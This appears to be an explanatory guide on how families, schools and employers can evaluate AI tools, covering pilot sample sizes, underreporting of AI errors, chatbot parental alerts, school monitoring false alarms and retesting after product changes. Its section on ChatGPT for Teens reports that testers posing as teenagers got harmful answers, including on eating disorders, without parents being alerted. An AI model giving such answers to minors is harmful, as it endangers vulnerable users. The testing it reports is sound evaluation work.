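Schools usually give a tool to whole classes. Pupils in a class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores resemble one another, and a 25th pupil adds less information than a pupil from another class would. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of all variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.15 and classes have 25 pupils, the trial must be larger by a factor of:

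1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

That makes 393 × 4.6 ≈ 1,808 pupils per group, or 73 classes. The whole trial needs 146 classes.

A school that tries the tutor in two classes and compares them with two others could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which hardly any teaching method achieves. The school would learn almost nothing from a result of "no significant difference", and a vendor who reports a large gain from a pilot this small has probably been lucky. Earlier test scores can help. If they explain half the variation both within and between classes, about 37 classes per group are enough, though most districts would still struggle to find that many in one grade.

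### Who can answer which questions alone?

| Question | Family | School | Large employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it understand this user, and does the user want it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How often does it cause everyday trouble, such as false alarms? | Yes, within weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Does it fail in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations? | No | Only if staff check about 300 | Yes |
| Does it catch nearly all rare events, such as falls? | No | No | Only with many users and a record of misses |
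| Does it improve learning or work modestly? | No | Seldom | Yes, if it can measure the work |
| Does it cause serious harm in rare cases? | No | No | Seldom |

Only the family can answer the first two questions, because no benchmark tests an AI with this particular grandmother. To learn about rare failures and modest benefits, families depend on independent testers and on vendors that publish what happened to many similar users.

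A large employer can do more by itself because it can assign the tool to individuals. With 786 employees and licences for half of them, it could detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on any measure it trusts. Employers often have too few licences for everyone at first, so they could allocate them by lottery. They might need far fewer people if each person does many comparable tasks, some with the AI and some without, as in METR's trials.

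One school can't measure a modest gain in learning, but ten districts with 15 classes each could, if they agreed to use the same tool and test and to choose at random which classes start first. Californian districts already share some of the work on privacy. Sequeira describes a standard agreement that vendors can sign and a searchable list of those that have signed it, so each district doesn't have to negotiate alone. A similar list of test results would be even more useful, because no district could run a proper trial of every tool it has access to. American districts had access to 3,001 digital tools on average, according to the same article.

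### What would a practicable pilot look like?

After middle school reading scores stopped rising in Sumner County Schools in Tennessee, superintendent Scott Langford wanted to know whether AI could give pupils immediate feedback and show teachers where pupils were struggling. The district tried Coursemojo for five days in one sixth-grade class, then in half of its sixth-grade classes, and then kept it.

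Five days are enough to find out whether pupils can use a tool and whether it disrupts the lesson, but far too short to measure learning. If the trial goes badly, only one class has lost a week. The second stage is better suited to measuring learning, because the half of the classes without the tool provides a comparison in the same district and year. But Sequeira doesn't report how Sumner chose the classes, what it measured or what result would have made it drop the tool. If keen teachers volunteered, their classes might have done better even without it. Another district could copy the stages and choose the classes at random, which takes almost no extra effort.

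Adults should try the tool first, as Leslie Eaves of the Southern Regional Education Board advises, to catch obvious faults. The pilot should then include the pupils most likely to have trouble with the tool, such as English learners. Pupils and their parents should know what the tool does and what it records, and be able to refuse it without losing marks or the teacher's help. An older person needs the same freedom to refuse. If she can't explain her reasons, taking off a watch or turning away from a robot counts as a refusal. The results should include everyone who refused or gave up, because otherwise a tool that only enthusiasts keep using can look excellent.

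A test should compare the AI with what people do now. For a reading tool, that means comparing it with the same number of minutes of ordinary reading lessons, then giving everyone the same test a few weeks later without AI. A family choosing a companion robot for a mother has no comparison group, but it can keep notes for two weeks before the robot arrives, four weeks with it and two more with it switched off. The family should also note any illness or bad weather, since either could distort the result.

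Before the pilot starts, the school should write down its main measure and which results would lead it to buy, extend the pilot or stop. Otherwise it may measure ten things and judge the tutor by the one that improved. Khan Academy's main measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because the pupils who kept practising were more motivated, so a pilot in a voluntary holiday club would make a tutor look more effective than it is. The vendor should agree not to change the model or its instructions during the pilot, or at least to report the date of any change.

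Rules for stopping early should mainly cover harm. A school might stop the trial at once if the tool gives dangerous advice or a pupil becomes distressed, and pause it if the tool misjudges English learners' work clearly more often than other pupils'. A family might stop when the mother asks, or when she has missed her lunch club two weeks in a row because of the robot. Good early results are a poor reason to stop, because checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If a district checks for a significant gain five times during a pilot and stops at the first one, that chance rises from 5% to about 14%.

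## How does the person who chose the AI find out that it is failing?

Once a pilot ends, the people who watched it go back to their own work, and what they hear about the AI depends mostly on its users. Much of the bad news gets lost on the way:

share of failures the proxy deployer hears about = share the user notices × share of those the user reports × share of reports that get through

Suppose staff notice half of an assistant's errors and mention a fifth of those, and half of what they mention reaches the manager who bought it. The manager then hears about 5% of the errors. Counting complaints is also a poor way to compare products, because the one with fewer complaints may make more errors. An assistant that makes 200 errors a month gets 10 complaints if the manager hears about 5% of them, while one that makes 60 errors gets 18 if the manager hears about 30%.

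### Why do users keep quiet?

A user may not notice an error, especially if they assume that someone else has checked the AI. Some evidence suggests that people base their trust in AI on assurance from institutions. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares surveys from 17 countries in late 2022 with more recent ones. In every country, assurance from organisations became a more important basis for trust in AI. In the study of certification labels, a label also raised trust, and a parent's or employer's choice of an AI could plausibly have the same effect. But neither result shows that approval makes people check less.

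People also rely on AI that nobody has approved. In the Melbourne survey, 70% used free public tools for work and 42% used tools from their employer. Two-thirds had used AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The last two figures cover all tools, so they don't show whether staff check an assistant less carefully when their employer provides it. An employer could find out by giving staff drafts from the assistant with planted errors, truthfully telling a random half that the IT department had tested it, and comparing how many errors each half catches.

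Staff who do notice an error may not want to mention it. More than half of the employees in the Melbourne survey had avoided revealing their use of AI and had presented its output as their own. This may be getting less common. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,037 working Americans for the software company WalkMe, the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year.

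Being open about using AI can hurt a person's standing at work. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 American office workers rated an imaginary colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Still, about three in four of the workers Atlassian surveyed said they were open about their own use.

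Fear of losing their jobs probably makes workers more secretive about using AI. *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI* (Caldwell, 2026) cites a ResumeBuilder survey in which 62.8% of workers who were anxious about layoffs had never told their manager that AI was doing some of their work. At companies that had already laid people off, the figure was 74.3%.

All these surveys ask about hiding the use of AI, not about hiding its errors. But if an employee presents an AI's report as their own work, a wrong figure in it looks like the employee's mistake, and the manager learns nothing about the AI. Workarounds hide failures too. An employee who finds the official assistant useless may quietly use a public chatbot instead, and the manager sees only that the work got done. At home, a mother who enjoys her robot may not mention its mistakes in case her daughter takes it away.

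### What does the user learn that the buyer doesn't?

A user who keeps quiet can still learn when to trust a device. *Wearing Trust* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used health wearables for at least four months. At first, they judged the devices by price, brand and appearance. One participant bought a device for over 300 yuan instead of a similar one for over 70 yuan because the cheaper one seemed "more like a toy".

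With use, participants compared the readings with how they felt. One ignored reports of bad sleep except on days when they were tired. Another trusted the device more when running, when its readings seemed accurate, than when sitting, when they were sometimes odd. In Lee and See's terms, this trust had temporal specificity, because it changed with the situation. A daughter who buys a watch for her father can also judge it by price and brand, but she never feels his heartbeat while looking at the reading, so her trust may continue to depend on price and brand, as his did at first.

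The participants trusted their devices without much understanding, however. Some took frequent updates and detailed graphs as signs of careful analysis, even when they couldn't explain the graphs. Checking a device against how one feels also fails when a problem has no symptoms. A man who believes his watch only when he feels unwell will dismiss a correct warning about an irregular heartbeat that he can't feel. Meng and colleagues didn't test the devices, so we don't know how often these rules of thumb were right.

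The person who chose the AI can learn a lot by asking the user about times when it seemed wrong, but shouldn't take the user's confidence as proof that it works.

### What do chatbot alerts tell parents?

Some chatbots can contact a parent directly, so the parent doesn't have to rely on the teenager to speak up. In ChatGPT, a parent and a teenager can link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company may then notify the parent if trained reviewers see a serious concern about self-harm or possible signs of disordered eating, or if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The parent gets a short description of the concern but no transcript. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does.

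Meta announced similar alerts in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. An AI flags the conversation and a person reviews it before Meta alerts the parent, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). In October, Meta added controls to its Meta AI app that let parents see the topics their children ask about, but not the conversations, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

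These tools monitor the teenager and give the parent little information about how well the AI is working. The parent will rightly get an alert about a teenager in despair even if the chatbot responds perfectly, but may get none if it gives dangerous diet advice to a teenager who shows no sign of distress. Meta's list of topics shows what the teenager asked about, but the parent would need to see the answers to judge the AI.

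It is unclear how many families use the alerts. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme, mentions only "good engagement from families" in its notes on an OpenAI briefing. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had not disclosed how many accounts were linked, how long alerts take, or how often they fail to arrive.

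Two groups, Common Sense Media and the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), have since tested the alerts by posing as teenagers. Common Sense Media published its results in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, and Brinsa describes CCDH's test in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

| | Common Sense Media | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| New linked accounts | More than a dozen | Four, in the US, Canada, the UK and Ireland |
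| Wait between linking and testing | Long enough on some accounts, too short on others | At least a day |
| Result | No alerts on new accounts, only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations | British and Irish parents alerted within 15 minutes, American and Canadian parents never |

Testers for Common Sense Media discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without setting off an alert, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Activation can take a few hours. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and still set off no timely alert (凤凰网, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). Common Sense Media receives money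 from OpenAI, but that is unlikely to explain its rating of "unacceptable risk".

The CCDH test largely answers OpenAI's objection, because its accounts had been linked for at least a day and two of the four parents still got no alert. It also casts doubt on Common Sense Media's suggestion that alerts depend on weeks of history, since two new accounts triggered them within minutes. With only four accounts, the true share of such cases that lead to an alert could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The figures in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) don't amount to a success rate of 0.4%, because a parent needs one alert about a worrying conversation, not one for every message in it.

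CCDH's researchers also judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, including half of those about eating disorders, yet none of the four parents got an alert about eating disorders. The questions were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer.

Parents can easily read too much into a lack of alerts. Suppose that one teenager in 50 has a crisis this year that shows in their chats, and that alerts catch half of these crises. If no alert comes, the chance that a particular teenager had such a crisis falls from 2% to about 1%. That is somewhat reassuring, but parents who therefore stop asking how their teenager is doing may end up knowing less than they would without alerts.

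Users can also report bad answers to the vendor, but the vendor may not respond. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin reported 20 harmful answers in September 2025. In two weeks they got one reply, which didn't specify which report it was about. OpenAI may have acted on the others without replying, but a report sent to the vendor doesn't inform the girl's parents.

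### What do false alarms cost?

A vendor could miss fewer crises by sending alerts more readily, but parents would then get more false alarms. Many schools already have experience of this from using software such as Gaggle, which scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to possible violence, bullying or self-harm.

In Lawrence, Kansas, the school monitoring software Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and two-thirds were non-issues, according to Futurism. If staff spent half an hour on each false alarm, they lost about 400 hours. A third of the alerts were real, compared with one in 20 in the earlier fall detector example, but a false alarm at school can lead to the police, while checking on a fall may take one phone call. An Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat describes a 13-year-old girl who was arrested over an online joke. Students in Lawrence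 have sued their district over the monitoring.

Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle's monitoring software flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, within a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. One pupil there had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. Pupils at an arts school may well write more such stories, so the software could raise more false alarms there than in the district as a whole.

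School officials defend even the false alarms, which one counsellor said gave her a chance to meet pupils she didn't know. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) said its monitoring had protected children, in one case by intercepting pornographic videos that a man had emailed to an 11-year-old girl. Neither such cases nor the counts of false alarms show how many children in danger the software missed.

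### Can anyone monitor the AI without watching the user?

Child safety groups generally want alerts to be more reliable. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. OpenAI accepts some false alarms, and wrote in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025) that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), the think tank ITIF favors parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards over bans, a position that is more convincing if the controls work.

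Privacy advocates worry that monitoring harms the person being watched. Education Week (2023) covers a report arguing that school surveillance erodes pupils' trust in staff. In the report's survey of 502 teenagers, about a third said they always felt watched, and 27% worried that schools could use the information to discipline them or their friends. A teenager who feels watched may take a difficult question to a chatbot that nobody monitors.

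Stored conversations can also end up with strangers. The Vancouver district accidentally gave almost 3,500 sensitive student documents to reporters who had asked it for records, according to Value The Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. The companion app Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Brinsa reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes users' chats, provided a court lets the company transfer them without asking users again.

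Many disability and ageing advocates appeal to the "dignity of risk", the idea that people should be free to take ordinary risks even if others would rather keep them safe. On this view, a daughter may check whether her mother's fall sensor works, but that doesn't entitle her to know when her mother gets up at night. A family dashboard can easily mix these two kinds of information. If it shows no movement by ten, the mother may be asleep or the battery may be flat. A battery warning would show whether the battery was flat without revealing anything about the mother's morning.

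Meng and colleagues recommend that wearables show how good the signal is, how long the person has worn the device, and when a reading is uncertain. If the father agrees to share his wearing time, his daughter can find out that he leaves the watch on the bedside table for half the day. A toy could report how often it failed to understand what a child said. A count of blocked replies would reveal more about the child, because a blocked reply suggests that the child raised a risky subject.

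A parent can also test the AI without seeing any of the child's conversations, by asking the same questions every few months on a second account with the same settings. This will miss faults that depend on what the chatbot remembers about the child. A button that lets the child send a single bad answer to a parent would help with those, if the child is old enough to recognise one. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature similarly lets adults name one person for OpenAI to notify about a serious suicide concern. An older woman could likewise decide which relative hears about her robot's faults.

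Schools and employers have enough users to check a random sample of answers with the names removed. If a reviewer finds 6 bad answers among 100, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 13%. Unlike a count of complaints, this estimate includes errors that users missed or were afraid to report, provided the reviewer can recognise them. Usage logs are much less informative. They show how often staff open an assistant, and perhaps how much they change its drafts, but staff may leave a draft unchanged because they didn't check it.

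Staff should know about such reviews. Caldwell cites a survey for the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, in which 94% of workers said they should know when AI is monitoring their work. It would also help if managers promised not to use the sample to judge individuals, since staff who fear punishment may move their work to a tool the reviews don't cover.

### When does a judgement expire?

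A vendor can change a product without the person who chose it doing anything. A parent who linked accounts when ChatGPT's parental controls first appeared would have seen several changes in less than a year.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls and self-harm alerts |
| January 2026 | OpenAI says it will use age prediction to give minors an under-18 experience automatically |
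| July 2026 | Alerts when OpenAI bans a linked teenager for violent activity |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, with new study tools and alerts about eating disorders |

OpenAI automatically places people in the last of these if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT shortly before the launch and asked the same questions again afterwards. Some protections held up, but others got worse. A new "Show me the answer" option also let teenagers skip the tutoring in Study mode. A parent who tested Study mode in July and saw it withhold an answer might have been wrong to expect the same in September.

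Products can improve just as fast, as the coding tools in METR's trials did, so an old test can also lead people to trust them too little. The user changes as well. When ChatGPT identifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, OpenAI removes the parental controls and turns off the teen protections.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, filters or settings, or the AI suddenly sounds different | The saved questions, including some in a long conversation |
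| The vendor promises a fix | The fault itself, since one AI toy failed again after such a promise |
| The user has a birthday that changes the settings, a new diagnosis or a new language of instruction | Whether the AI still understands and suits this person |
| The user starts using it for something else, such as confiding in a homework tutor | The new use, as if it were a new product |
| The vendor goes bankrupt or gets a new owner | Who holds the recordings, and whether repairs and alerts will continue |
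| A user reports a serious error, or an outside test finds one | The same error on the user's own version |

Vendors don't announce every change, so testing on fixed dates is also worthwhile. ChatGPT's protections for teenagers changed three times in the eleven months after the first parental controls, so a parent who checked only once a year would usually have been relying on a test of an older version. Checking every three months makes more sense for such a chatbot, and a short set of saved questions makes it easy. A fall sensor whose software rarely changes may need a full test less often, but its battery and the wearer's habits still need regular checks.
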